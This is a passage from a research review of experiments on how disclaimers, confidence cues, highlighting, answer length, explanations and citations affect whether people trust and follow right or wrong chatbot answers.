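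Unlike ChatGPT's footer, the reminders were part of the reply and varied in wording, so students may have found them harder to ignore. But nobody in the course saw the same reminders in a footer or at the top, so the trial cannot show that their position helped. The instruction to mention limitations may also have changed the rest of the tutor's replies. The tutor's advice was often bad, so students who ignored it did better. With a good tutor, the same caution might have lowered their scores.

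A disclaimer before the answer worked no better than ChatGPT's wording did after an article. Researchers in Germany asked 508 adults to imagine that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen with nanoparticles, then showed them a conversation with a chatbot about it. Half first read that the source of the chatbot's data was unknown and might be of poor quality. They rated the chatbot slightly less objective than the other half did, but not significantly less trustworthy, and found its information about as credible. The information was correct, so a large drop in credibility would have been harmful.

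In that experiment, 55% of participants failed a check on whether they remembered what they had read about the data. The results were much the same when the researchers analysed only the participants who passed, so making the disclaimer more noticeable might not have been enough.

In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people to judge 15 short chatbot answers about problems such as chest pain and a child's fever. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. The answers with disclaimers also differed from the others in accuracy and tone, so this survey is weak evidence either way. Some participants clearly needed a warning, since between 11% and 36% of them, depending on the answer, agreed that inaccurate advice was accurate.

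In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed 18 studies relevant to chatbots run by companies, hospitals and other organisations. They concluded that general warnings are among the easiest measures to adopt but have the weakest and most mixed effects. Few of the studies came from real organisations' chatbots. Most, including Jessica Bo's later comparison of a disclaimer with highlighting, came from related settings such as AI-assisted search and quizzes.

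Blanchard and colleagues separate three things that a disclaimer might change: whether people doubt an answer, whether they check it, and whether they rely on it. Nearly all the studies measured reliance, but few measured doubt or checking. So when a disclaimer fails, it is often unclear whether people overlooked it, dismissed it, or tried to check the answer and couldn't. This matters to designers because moving the disclaimer mainly helps when people have overlooked it.

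An organisation may also want a disclaimer for legal protection, but that protection seems limited. Blanchard and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its website's chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the same site. A reader who already has an answer has little reason to look for a page that contradicts it, or to click through to a disclaimer.

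### When a disclaimer reassures people

Some people take a disclaimer as a sign of quality. In *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, a study of voice assistants that gave medical information, most participants took the disclaimer as a reminder to be careful, but several thought it made the assistant seem more professional. One said that "real companies always have a disclaimer". Another participant found the advice itself more credible without the disclaimer.

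A disclaimer could therefore make people think better of the company and also make them warier of the answer. If the first effect were stronger, placing the disclaimer more prominently would make things worse. These comments come from interviews and do not show how common the reaction is or whether it leads anyone to follow bad advice.

Caregivers' reactions to disclaimers in AI medical answers depended on the question. Huang, Cecil and colleagues, in *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots*, asked 191 caregivers to rate answers from the AI model GPT-4o about children's infections. Disclaimers drew 23 favourable comments and 18 unfavourable ones. Caregivers often welcomed them in answers about doses or potentially serious symptoms, but some found them redundant or patronising in answers that gave basic facts. One caregiver complained that they "reduce confidence in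 the advice" by making every answer seem equally uncertain.

The caregivers' comments support placing disclaimers only where the stakes are high. They are weaker evidence about whether this is safe, because the caregivers were rating answers, not acting on them. For example, a parent who wrongly thinks a symptom is trivial may be annoyed by a warning she needs.

### Testing the position itself

Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, did vary the position of disclaimers, in a small exploratory survey. He showed 52 people short paragraphs of advice about finance, medicine and AI, with a disclaimer in one of three formats or none at all. After each paragraph, they rated how much the disclaimer had influenced their opinion, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very strongly):

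| Disclaimer | Average rating of its influence |
|---|---|
| None | 3.12 |
| After the paragraph, ordinary type | 3.23 |
| After the paragraph, bold type | 3.40 |
| Before the paragraph, as a banner | 3.26 |

The differences between positions were not statistically significant. People in the first row saw no disclaimer but still reported that it moderately influenced them, which is a reason to distrust the measure. They may have been rating their general caution or choosing a number near the middle of the scale. The survey also did not measure whether disclaimers helped people reject wrong advice. Its evidence is too weak to show whether position matters.

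Permanent footers and disclaimers behind a click are both widely used, but none of these experiments on AI disclaimers compared either with other positions. The evidence about footers is indirect. Spearing and colleagues and Kiyak and colleagues both put ChatGPT's standard wording somewhere more noticeable than the bottom of the screen, and neither found an effect. The same words in a footer are unlikely to have more effect on someone who has already seen them hundreds of times.

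People's reading of product labels and the advantage of specific corrections over general warnings are reasonable grounds for putting a caveat beside the claim. That is probably the best place for it when a figure could be dangerous if wrong, such as a drug dose. But the experiments have not separated the benefit of the caveat's position from the benefit of naming what to check.

A direct test would put the same one-sentence warning in each of the five positions, with both right and wrong answers. The researchers would record what people did immediately and what they remembered a week later. Other groups could see a general disclaimer instead of a specific caveat, which would separate the effect of position from the effect of wording.

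Such a test would have to be large. Suppose people follow a wrong answer 60% of the time with the warning in one position and 50% of the time with it in another. If each person saw one wrong answer, researchers would need about 385 people for each position, or roughly 1,900 for all five, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would also have to count everyone whose warning was behind a click, including those who never clicked. Otherwise they would be comparing the most curious readers in that group with all the readers in the others.

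## Ways of showing that an answer may be wrong

A disclaimer has the same wording whether the answer above it is right or wrong. An uncertainty cue varies from answer to answer, because it signals how likely a particular answer, or one part of it, is to be right. Suppose the chatbot that told the man with toothache to take 6 grams of paracetamol had some internal sign that the figure was doubtful. Its developer could show him that sign in at least five ways:

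| Cue | What the man sees | What the system needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase | "I'm not sure, but the limit seems to be 6 grams" | A confidence score for the answer and wording to match | He can't tell how unsure "not sure" is |
| Label | "Low confidence" under the answer | A score and a cut-off between low and high | An error just above the cut-off gets "high confidence" |
| Percentage | "30% confident" | A score that matches how often such answers are right | He takes the number to mean something else |
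| Highlighting | "6 grams" on a red background | A score for each word or claim | The colour falls on harmless words, and he assumes the rest is safe |
| Withholding | "The daily limit is [..]" | A reliable check of each claim | A correct figure disappears, or a wrong one stays |

### Where the signal comes from

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes three main ways to estimate how uncertain a model is. One uses the probabilities that the model computes as it writes. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens and gives every possible next token a probability. If the "6" in "6 grams" had a probability of 0.35, its uncertainty score would be 0.65.

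That score measures how predictable a word was, not whether the claim is true. A model might divide its probability between "paracetamol" and "acetaminophen", two names for the same drug, so either word would look doubtful even though the fact was not in doubt. It might also give a probability of 0.95 to a "6" that is wrong.

Another method is to ask the model how likely it is to be right, as a percentage. This can be done for a whole answer or a single step of reasoning, but the percentages tend to be too high. The last method is to ask the same question several times and compare the replies. If six replies give 4 grams and four give 6 grams, the disagreement is a sign that the answer may be wrong. This method takes more computation, and it misses any mistake that the model makes every time.

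### High confidence in a wrong answer

A cue directly helps readers tell wrong answers from right ones only if it appears on a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and readers follow 80% of all answers when there are no labels. The developer then labels 70 of the wrong answers and 90 of the 900 right ones "low confidence", and the rest "high confidence". Readers now follow 40% of the low-confidence answers and, reassured by the label, 90% of the high-confidence ones.

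| | Wrong answers | Followed without labels | Followed with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "low confidence" | 70 | 56 | 28 |
| Labelled "high confidence" | 30 | 24 | 27 |
| All wrong answers | 100 | 80 | 55 |

The labels help overall. Readers follow 25 fewer wrong answers, and they follow 765 right ones instead of 720. But readers who get a wrong answer with a high-confidence label are worse off than they would be without labels, since they follow 27 of these 30 errors instead of 24. If the developer had assigned the same 160 low-confidence labels at random, readers would have followed 82% of both the wrong answers and the right ones.

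As models improve, even a good low-confidence label gives more false alarms for each error it catches. In the example, 44% of the answers labelled low-confidence are wrong. If only 2% of all answers were wrong and the label still flagged the same proportions of right and wrong answers, that share would fall to 12.5%. A reader who checked every labelled answer would then find seven correct answers for every error, and might start to dismiss the label the way doctors dismiss prescribing alerts.

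### What models know and readers don't

The probabilities a model assigns to its answers can separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but readers of ordinary AI answers don't see them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this information readers miss. They showed 301 people answers from three OpenAI and Google models. Each person read answers to 40 exam or trivia questions, with the AI's explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

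The researchers then compared these estimates with the models' own probabilities, using the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is guesswork and 100% is perfect. The models' probabilities scored 75% to 78%, while people who read the models' normal explanations scored 59% or 60%. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not clearly better at judging answers on it.

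A second experiment varied the length of the explanation. On some questions, people saw only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". On others, they saw a short or a long explanation. The long ones were typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. Longer explanations made people more confident in both right and wrong answers, but no better at telling them apart. Their average AUC was 54% with long explanations and 57% with the bare sentence.

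The same experiment varied whether the explanation began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". People's confidence rose and fell with the wording. Steyvers and colleagues then selected the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's probability. In those cases, people estimated the model's accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

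This is good evidence that honest wording could help, but it comes from sorting the results after the experiment. Nobody in it used a chatbot whose wording was consistently honest. Someone who did might learn to rely on the phrases or stop noticing them.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence also didn't improve people's own answers. On the exam questions, they chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions. They had learned when to doubt the AI's answer but didn't know enough to find a better one. The man with toothache can do better because he can check the packet.

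### "I'm not sure, but…"

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the first large tests of phrases expressing doubt in which participants could check the answers. In the study, 404 US adults answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, using any source they liked. Most participants also saw answers from an AI search engine, half of which were wrong. For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…". For another, the phrase was impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but it seems…". A control group saw the answers without such phrases.

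The personal phrase worked better. People who saw it answered 73% of the questions correctly, compared with 64% in the control group. The impersonal group scored 68%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. People who had no AI answers scored 74%. The groups with AI answers did no better than that partly because the AI was wrong half the time, far more often than current models are on most questions.

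Kim and colleagues also looked separately at the AI's right and wrong answers. The table counts an answer as followed if the participant gave the same one:

| Group | AI answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No phrase | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| Personal | No phrase | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| Personal | "I'm not sure, but…" | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal | No phrase | 94.8% | 67.2% |
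| Impersonal | "It's not clear, but…" | 83.1% | 52.0% |

The phrases reduced the share of wrong answers followed more than the share of right ones, but they did not clearly improve people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, as measured by the discrimination index d′. In the personal group, d′ was 1.26 for answers without the phrase and 1.29 for answers with it, so the phrase mainly made people warier of the answer it was attached to. In the impersonal group, d′ fell from 1.18 to 0.91.

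The researchers had added the phrases to answers at random, so the phrases could only prompt people to check, not help them pick out the wrong answers. People in the personal group said they searched the internet for 34% of the answers with the phrase and 23% of those without it. They also did better than the control group on answers without the phrase, perhaps because a few expressions of doubt had made them more careful throughout. The separate figures for right and wrong AI answers come from an exploratory analysis with wide margins of error.

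People also interpreted the doubt differently depending on the phrase they saw. Of those who saw "I'm not sure", 21% attributed the doubt to the AI's limits, compared with 7% of those who saw the impersonal phrase. The impersonal group more often attributed it to conflicting information or a hard question. A few participants thought the phrase was there for legal reasons, "to absolve it of responsibility in the event it is wrong", which would give them little reason to check the answer.

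People who saw the personal phrase were also less willing to use the system again, so a company has a reason to prefer the weaker wording. A chatbot's natural hedges may also be little better than random ones, since Kelly and colleagues' results don't show whether models hedge more when they are wrong.

### Highlighting doubtful words

Highlighting can show readers what to check. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose between pairs of cars for a delivery business. The better car had more cargo space relative to its length. In the first experiment, 90 people used either an ordinary search engine or an AI search tool. The AI users were faster and about as accurate when the tool's figures were right.

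The last pair of cars included a Toyota 4Runner. The AI tool tended to give the 4Runner's cargo space with the rear seats up, although the task called for it with the seats down. This made the roomier car look smaller, and people relied too much on the wrong figure. In a second experiment, some of the AI users saw colour-coded highlighting based on the tool's confidence. These users spotted wrong information substantially more often and made better choices, while most other measures hardly changed.

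The conditions favoured highlighting because the mistake was in a single number, which readers could look up. A wrong paracetamol dose is a similar mistake, but an error in a chain of reasoning may not be in any one word.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested highlighting on reasoning. They recruited 400 people to answer two difficult questions from the US law school admission test and estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. People answered each question alone, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and answered again. The advice was equally likely to be right or wrong on the law school questions, and it came in one of four versions:

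- The plain version recommended an answer and explained it.
- The disclaimer version added a reminder to verify the information.
- The highlighted version marked words to which the model had given a low probability, in red if the probability was below about 37% and in pink if it was below about 61%.
- The implicit version gave the reasoning and left people to work out the answer it supported.

The table shows how often people switched to the AI's answer on the law school questions when their own first answer was different. The last column gives the d′ implied by the two percentages:

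| Version | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
| Highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| Implicit | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

With highlighting, the share of wrong advice that people followed fell by 18 percentage points, but the share of right advice they followed also fell, by 14 points. Most of the change came from people being more cautious about advice in general, so measuring only wrong advice would have made highlighting look more successful than it was.

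The disclaimer seems to have done much better, which is surprising because disclaimers achieved little in most other experiments. The result may be a fluke, since it was the only statistically significant one of the 12 comparisons Bo and colleagues made of how often people followed good and bad advice, and it was barely significant (p = 0.04). The comparisons covered three altered versions, two tasks and several definitions of reliance. With the jars, the disclaimer made no clear difference to people's ability to tell good advice from bad.

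The implicit version, which made people finish the calculation themselves, did worst with the jars. People using it moved more than halfway towards the AI's estimate 45% of the time, both when doing so would help and when it would not. Relative to the time they took on their first attempt, they also spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people with the plain version. The extra effort may have led them to ignore the advice instead of examining it.

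On the law school questions, people who saw the highlighting also gained more confidence after wrongly following or rejecting the advice than after deciding correctly. They found the advice less accurate and less helpful than people who saw the plain version did. The researchers had altered some of the AI's recommendations to make them wrong, so there was no reason to expect the highlighted words to coincide with the mistakes. Participants were also not supposed to consult other sources, which made it harder to act on a doubt.

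More detailed cues are not necessarily better. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang gave 192 people the same eight medical questions and AI answers, with half of the answers wrong. Some people saw no uncertainty cue. Others saw a bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or a red background behind uncertain words.

Marking individual words made people agree with the AI more often. The diagram led people to do fewer checks of their own, such as internet searches, but didn't make them agree with the AI more. Both the bar and the diagram made people less confident in their own answers. None of the cues reliably improved accuracy.

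Highlighted words increased agreement, possibly because most words had little or no colour, which could have suggested that they were safe. People may have treated the diagram as a check in itself. If so, a cue can do harm by replacing the search that would have found the error. Villavicencio and colleagues wanted to reproduce how such scores normally behave, so they did not choose answers for which the scores were accurate. Their results therefore apply to the imperfect cues that developers can easily build, and a more accurate signal might do better.

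### What readers think "confidence" means

Labels and percentages seem simpler than coloured words, but readers disagree about what they measure. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, a project by researchers at the University of Copenhagen and Meta, combined interviews, a survey and a large experiment. All eight people they interviewed wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they had different ideas of what a figure such as "85% confident" would tell them:

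| Reading of "85% confident" | What the reader might do |
|---|---|
| The answer has an 85% chance of being right | Check it if a mistake would be serious |
| 85% of the answer is accurate | Look for the part that is wrong |
| 85% of the answer comes from the source it cites | Trust it as much as the source |
| The AI has already checked the answer | Skip the check |

The last reading is the most dangerous. One participant said of a very confident answer, "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Several people switched between readings during one interview, so choosing a better word than "confidence" may not solve the problem. They also wanted to know how the system had arrived at the number.

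The interviews covered only eight people, all under 30, so they can't show how common each reading is. But they show that an accurate percentage can mislead. If "85%" means that 85% of such answers are right, but a reader thinks it means someone has checked this one, she will follow the 15% that are wrong with more confidence than she would have without the percentage.

In a survey of 1,000 US adults who used AI chatbots at least once a month, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health, compared with 59% for everyday questions such as recipes. Yet asking the AI for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often searched online or looked at the AI's sources. Nearly 95% said they checked answers sometimes but not always.

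### Labels and percentages in a large experiment

For the experiment, Warren and colleagues recruited 5,151 US adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person looked at one screenshot of a chatbot's answer for at least 30 seconds. The question was about snake plant care, a simple physics calculation or the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. Half of the versions were wrong. The wrong labetalol answer, for example, gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

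Some people saw no cue. The others saw one of the following:

- a label reading high or low confidence
- the same message in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for the answer's sources
- source icons with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt, such as "Plant experts agree".

People then rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5, along with their trust in the chatbot and their general impression of it. Afterwards they learned whether the answer was right and rated the chatbot again.

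People could barely tell right answers from wrong ones on their own. Among those who saw a confidence cue, the average accuracy rating was 3.77 for right answers and 3.62 for wrong ones. It was also 3.77 for answers with a high-confidence cue and 3.62 for those with a low-confidence cue. A high-confidence cue therefore raised an answer's rating about as much as being right did.

The researchers assigned the cues regardless of whether the answer was right. They found no sign that a high-confidence cue raised ratings more for right answers than for wrong ones. So a "high confidence" cue on the labetalol overdose would probably make it look slightly more accurate, as in the invented example.

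The results suggest that if a cue had always shown high confidence for right answers and low confidence for wrong ones, the gap in ratings would have been about 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30 points, or a third of a standard deviation. That would double readers' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but they would still rate many wrong answers as accurate. People might give more weight to a cue after weeks of finding it reliable, but a study using a single screenshot cannot test this.

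The choice of cue mattered even less. Before people learned whether the answer was right, trust was a little higher (0.13 standard deviations) with the label than with the percentage. The prominent bubble did no better than the plain label and left people with a slightly worse impression of the chatbot. No cue clearly did better than another on perceived accuracy, and ratings were often about the same with a cue as without one.

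Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels because numbers seemed more exact, yet the percentage produced the lowest trust in the experiment. A figure of 85% reminds readers that the answer could be wrong, which "high confidence" may not do. The lower trust is not necessarily a fault, since half of the answers were wrong and a good cue would not have increased trust in all of them.

Once people knew whether the answer was right, their trust no longer differed between cues. It was nearly two standard deviations higher for right answers than for wrong ones, whichever cue they had seen. Cues may still help readers at home, who often never find out that an answer is wrong, whereas someone who has just learned this no longer needs a cue.

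The revelation is more informative about how much trust the company could lose through a misplaced cue. Trust fell by an average of 0.57 points among people who had seen a high-confidence cue and 0.41 among those who had seen a low-confidence one, with right and wrong answers combined. The researchers conclude that a confident mistake damages trust more than needless doubt about a right answer, and suggest that cues should understate confidence rather than overstate it. Part of the larger fall may reflect the higher trust that group had felt beforehand. Cautious cues also lead readers to reject more right answers, so they are better suited to questions where a mistake could be dangerous, such as drug doses, than to lower-stakes questions, such as those about house plants.

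Participants rated medical answers as less accurate than the others, with or without a cue. Warren and colleagues suggest that cues had less influence on medical questions, where people say they need them most. But in their main analysis of perceived accuracy, the effect of high or low confidence did not differ significantly between topics.

The main limitation of Warren and colleagues' experiment is that participants didn't have to do anything with the answer. It measured perceptions, which can change without any change in reliance. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) asked 26 researchers to edit AI-written text about scientific papers. One version of the tool showed which of the AI's claims had no support in the papers. The researchers trusted the AI less with this version than with one that gave ordinary citations, but kept about as much of its text. Checking was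 hard work and they had little time. A small effect on trust could likewise accompany a larger effect on behaviour, so Warren and colleagues' results don't rule out a useful cue.

### Leaving doubtful claims out

If a system can identify a doubtful claim, it could remove the claim instead of marking it. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) tested this with 148 employees of their company, IBM. The participants read short biographies written by ChatGPT, in which 43% of the facts were wrong. They then judged whether a statement about the person was correct, and could follow a link to Wikipedia to check.

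A typical sentence might read, "He studied architecture before moving to Paris in 1950". If the move to Paris was doubtful, the system could remove it, leaving "He studied architecture [..]", or make it vaguer, such as "He studied architecture before moving to another country in the 1950s". Other participants saw the original text, with or without highlighting.

| Version | Statements judged correctly | Trust in the AI (1 to 5) |
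|---|---|---|
| Original text | 78% | 3.22 |
| Doubtful parts highlighted | 66% | 3.23 |
| Reliable parts highlighted | 78% | 3.31 |
| Doubtful parts removed | 86% | 3.87 |
| Doubtful parts made vague | 90% | 3.87 |

People did significantly better when the doubtful parts were missing or vague than when they were highlighted. They also did better than people who saw the original text, but that difference was not statistically significant. People who saw highlighting scored lowest of all, and they opened the Wikipedia link for 37% of the biographies, compared with 58% for those who saw the original text. Chance could explain both differences between highlighting and the original text, but they fit the worry that people may rely on a cue instead of checking.

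Hiding had an advantage in this experiment that no chatbot has, because human annotators had already decided which facts were wrong, and Do and Geyer corrected the vague versions by hand. An automatic filter would make mistakes. The average biography contained 34 facts, about 15 of them wrong. If a filter removed 70% of the wrong facts and 10% of the right ones, about 20% of the remaining facts would still be wrong, and nothing in the text would mark them. If readers trusted the shorter version more, as they did in the experiment, they might be less likely to check it.

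Hiding a single dangerous figure is still attractive. If the man with toothache reads "The daily limit is [..]", he knows what is missing and can find it on the packet. Making the figure vague would be worse, since "a few grams" could mean 3 or 6 grams.

Removing a warning is riskier than removing a reassurance, because the reader may not know what to look for. Suppose a filter deletes a sentence telling a woman on warfarin that ibuprofen could cause dangerous bleeding, because it cannot confirm the claim. She sees a gap but has no reason to connect it with her warfarin. A system that withholds claims should therefore need much stronger grounds to remove a warning.

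## Length, layout, explanations and sources

Chatbots rarely give an answer on its own. Along with "6 grams", the man with toothache might get a paragraph about how the liver breaks down paracetamol, advice in bullet points and three links. These additions make the answer look better supported, even though the figure is still wrong. Some of them could also help him find the mistake, since a link may lead to a page with the correct limit.

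### How much text surrounds the answer

A longer answer gives readers more to check, but Steyvers and colleagues found that it can also make them more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment suggesting that a medium length may work best.

The researchers gave 24 professionals 15 problems from a test of critical thinking, each with an answer from OpenAI's GPT-5, and asked whether the answer was correct. Eight of the answers were correct. In the other seven, the researchers had left the reasoning alone but made the conclusion wrong. The answers ran from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers sorted them into thirds by length. The table gives the estimates from their statistical model, with the d′ that those estimates imply:

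| Length | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | 95% confidence interval for wrong answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 71.5% | 24.5% | 13% to 42% | −0.12 |
| Medium | 81.1% | 54.2% | 36% to 71% | 0.99 |
| Long | 79.5% | 30.7% | 17% to 49% | 0.32 |

Participants recognized wrong answers as wrong 54% of the time when the answers were medium length, 25% when they were short and 31% when they were long. For short answers, d′ is below zero because participants accepted wrong ones slightly more often than right ones.

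The confidence intervals are wide and overlap, and the study used even fewer answers than participants. The seven wrong answers were split into three length groups, so each group had only two or three. Friedman and colleagues did not show the same answer at different lengths, so the medium group may have contained the mistakes that were easiest to spot. The "long" answers were also no more than 150 words, about one substantial paragraph. A better test would present each answer in versions of 50, 100 and 150 words with the same content, which is close to what they propose for future work.

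### Bullets, headings and bold type

CNTI's *Interviewees see AI chatbots as fast, easy, personalized, customizable and friendly* describes interviews with regular chatbot users in the United States and India. They praised answers with short bullet points under clear headings, selective bold type and plenty of white space, and one called the result "really easy on the eyes". The layout seemed to matter to them as much as the content. But the interviews do not show whether the layout helped anyone understand an answer or notice a mistake in it.

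The closest evidence on layout comes from experiments with drug information. Brick and colleagues' table helped people answer more questions correctly than prose did, and bold red type kept minor side effects from weakening readers' impression of serious ones. The information was accurate in both experiments, so neither tested whether layout helps readers catch errors. Friedman and colleagues write that there has been comparatively little research on how paragraphs and bullet points affect the way people take in AI answers.

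Bullet points could help or harm the man with toothache. A line containing only "Maximum: 6 grams a day" is easy to check against the packet. But a short bullet may leave out a condition that a full sentence would have included, such as a lower limit for people with liver disease.

A chatbot may put a dose in bold because the dose is what the user asked for, so a wrong dose gets the same emphasis as a right one. The emphasis may draw the user's attention to the figure they most need to check, or make them more willing to believe it. An experiment could separate these effects by showing people right and wrong answers, both with and without bold type, and counting how many of each they follow.

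### Text that is easy to read

People tend to treat the ease of taking in information, which psychologists call "processing fluency", as a sign of truth. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People were more likely to judge a statement true when it was easy to read.

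Making text harder to read is not a reliable way to make readers think more carefully. One experiment found that people solved more trick mathematics problems when the font was hard to read, supposedly because the effort made them think. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) combined that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect. This result is about reasoning, so it doesn't settle whether statements seem truer when they are easier to read.

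AI models write smoothly whether they are right or wrong, so a reader who takes smooth prose as a sign of accuracy will become more confident in wrong answers as well as right ones.

The speed at which text appears on screen can affect how people judge it. Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025), in *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, asked 297 people to imagine writing with AI tools that displayed text in different ways. People found 600 words a minute more comfortable than 160 or 6,000 and rated the text highest in quality at that speed, which is slightly faster than most people read. Tools that filled in the text backwards or in random order seemed less trustworthy. The researchers found no evidence that the display changed people's willingness to adopt a tool, and they did not test whether people noticed errors.

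### Explanations and links compared

The most useful experiment on explanations and links recorded whether people followed right and wrong answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 US adults eight difficult questions with two possible answers each, such as whether all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young. (They don't, because echidnas also lay eggs.) Sunnie Kim also led the earlier experiment on the phrase "I'm not sure, but".

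Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Some answers were a single sentence, while others added an explanation, three links or both. Participants could open the links but not search the web. The researchers kept every explanation to one paragraph, so their results do not cover bulleted answers.

The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta, with the d′ that these percentages imply:

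| Format | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| With links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| With explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

People followed wrong answers more often than right ones in the first two rows because the researchers had chosen misleading questions, each of which fewer than half of the people in a pilot test had answered correctly. The differences between formats are therefore more informative than the percentages.

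Explanations made people more likely to follow both right and wrong answers. When a wrong answer had no explanation or links, participants wrote a follow-up question 65% of the time, but when it had an explanation, they did so only 28% of the time. A follow-up question might expose a mistake, so an explanation can remove a chance to catch it.

An AI model can write a plausible explanation for almost any answer. Kim and colleagues produced explanations for wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why each one was correct, then making only minor edits. Yet in a separate study, where they watched 16 people use ChatGPT, many believed its explanations described at least partly how it had reached its answers.

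Links had a better effect than explanations. In answers without an explanation, links raised the share of right answers people followed by about 6 percentage points and lowered the share of wrong ones they followed by 10. Adding links to answers that had an explanation led people, on average, to follow slightly more right answers and about 6 percentage points fewer wrong ones.

It is harder to decide whether to remove the explanation and leave only the links. Doing so reduced the share of wrong answers that people followed by 8.7 percentage points, but it also reduced the share of right answers they followed by 6.5 points. Under the break-even formula for comparing formats, removing the explanation is worthwhile at a 10% error rate only if following a wrong answer does at least about 7 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. At a 2% error rate, it would have to do about 37 times as much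 harm. Both ratios assume that people would respond to a more reliable chatbot as they responded to Theta.

### Explanations that contradict themselves

An explanation can also contain evidence that its answer is wrong. Three of the 12 explanations for Theta's wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half.

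People still followed wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. The contradictions arose naturally in three answers, so something else about those questions may explain part of the difference.

The wrong answers in Friedman and colleagues' study had a similar flaw, in that the conclusion no longer matched the reasoning. One participant said that "there is a switch at the end", but many others missed it, especially in the short and long answers.

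Kim and colleagues suggest using software to find and highlight contradictions. The highlights would give readers a specific reason to doubt an answer, but the software would miss a consistent error, such as an answer that gives 6 grams as the limit throughout.

### Links as a sign of quality

Other experiments found that links raise trust even when they do not support the answer. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, while others saw one or five after each answer, shown as small numbers that displayed a web address when hovered over. For some participants, the citations came from a web search for the answer, while for others they were taken at random from earlier participants' questions.

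Citations raised trust even when they were random, but relevant ones raised it more. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Participants hovered over a citation number in only about 10% of answers with citations (193 of 1,976). Those who didn't hover saw the same numbers whether the citations were relevant or random, so the lower trust in random ones probably came from the few who hovered. When participants hovered over random citations, their average trust was 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citations.

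People who checked a citation trusted the answer less. Checking may have lowered their trust, or they may have checked because they already had doubts.

In a much larger experiment, Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 US adults AI answers from Google on nine topics, including gun control, inflation and adult vaccines. The wording of the answers stayed the same while the researchers changed what surrounded it. Participants rated their trust on a 7-point scale:

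| Change to the display | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| Adding links | +0.09 |
| Replacing one valid link with a broken or irrelevant one | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Adding colours to show how certain claims were | −0.16 |
| Colouring only the uncertain claims instead of both certain and uncertain ones | −0.34 |
| Saying that few users found such answers helpful, instead of many | −0.21 |
| Explaining how AI search works | −0.01 (not significant) |

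The effect of links was small, and it was not statistically significant for the questions on health care and vaccines. The invalid links were hard to notice because no answer had more than one, and most looked normal until someone clicked on them. The result shows that people rarely detected a single bad link, but it does not show that they would trust an answer in which every link was broken.

The user ratings had even less connection with accuracy, because the researchers had chosen the percentages at random. A low rating still reduced trust.

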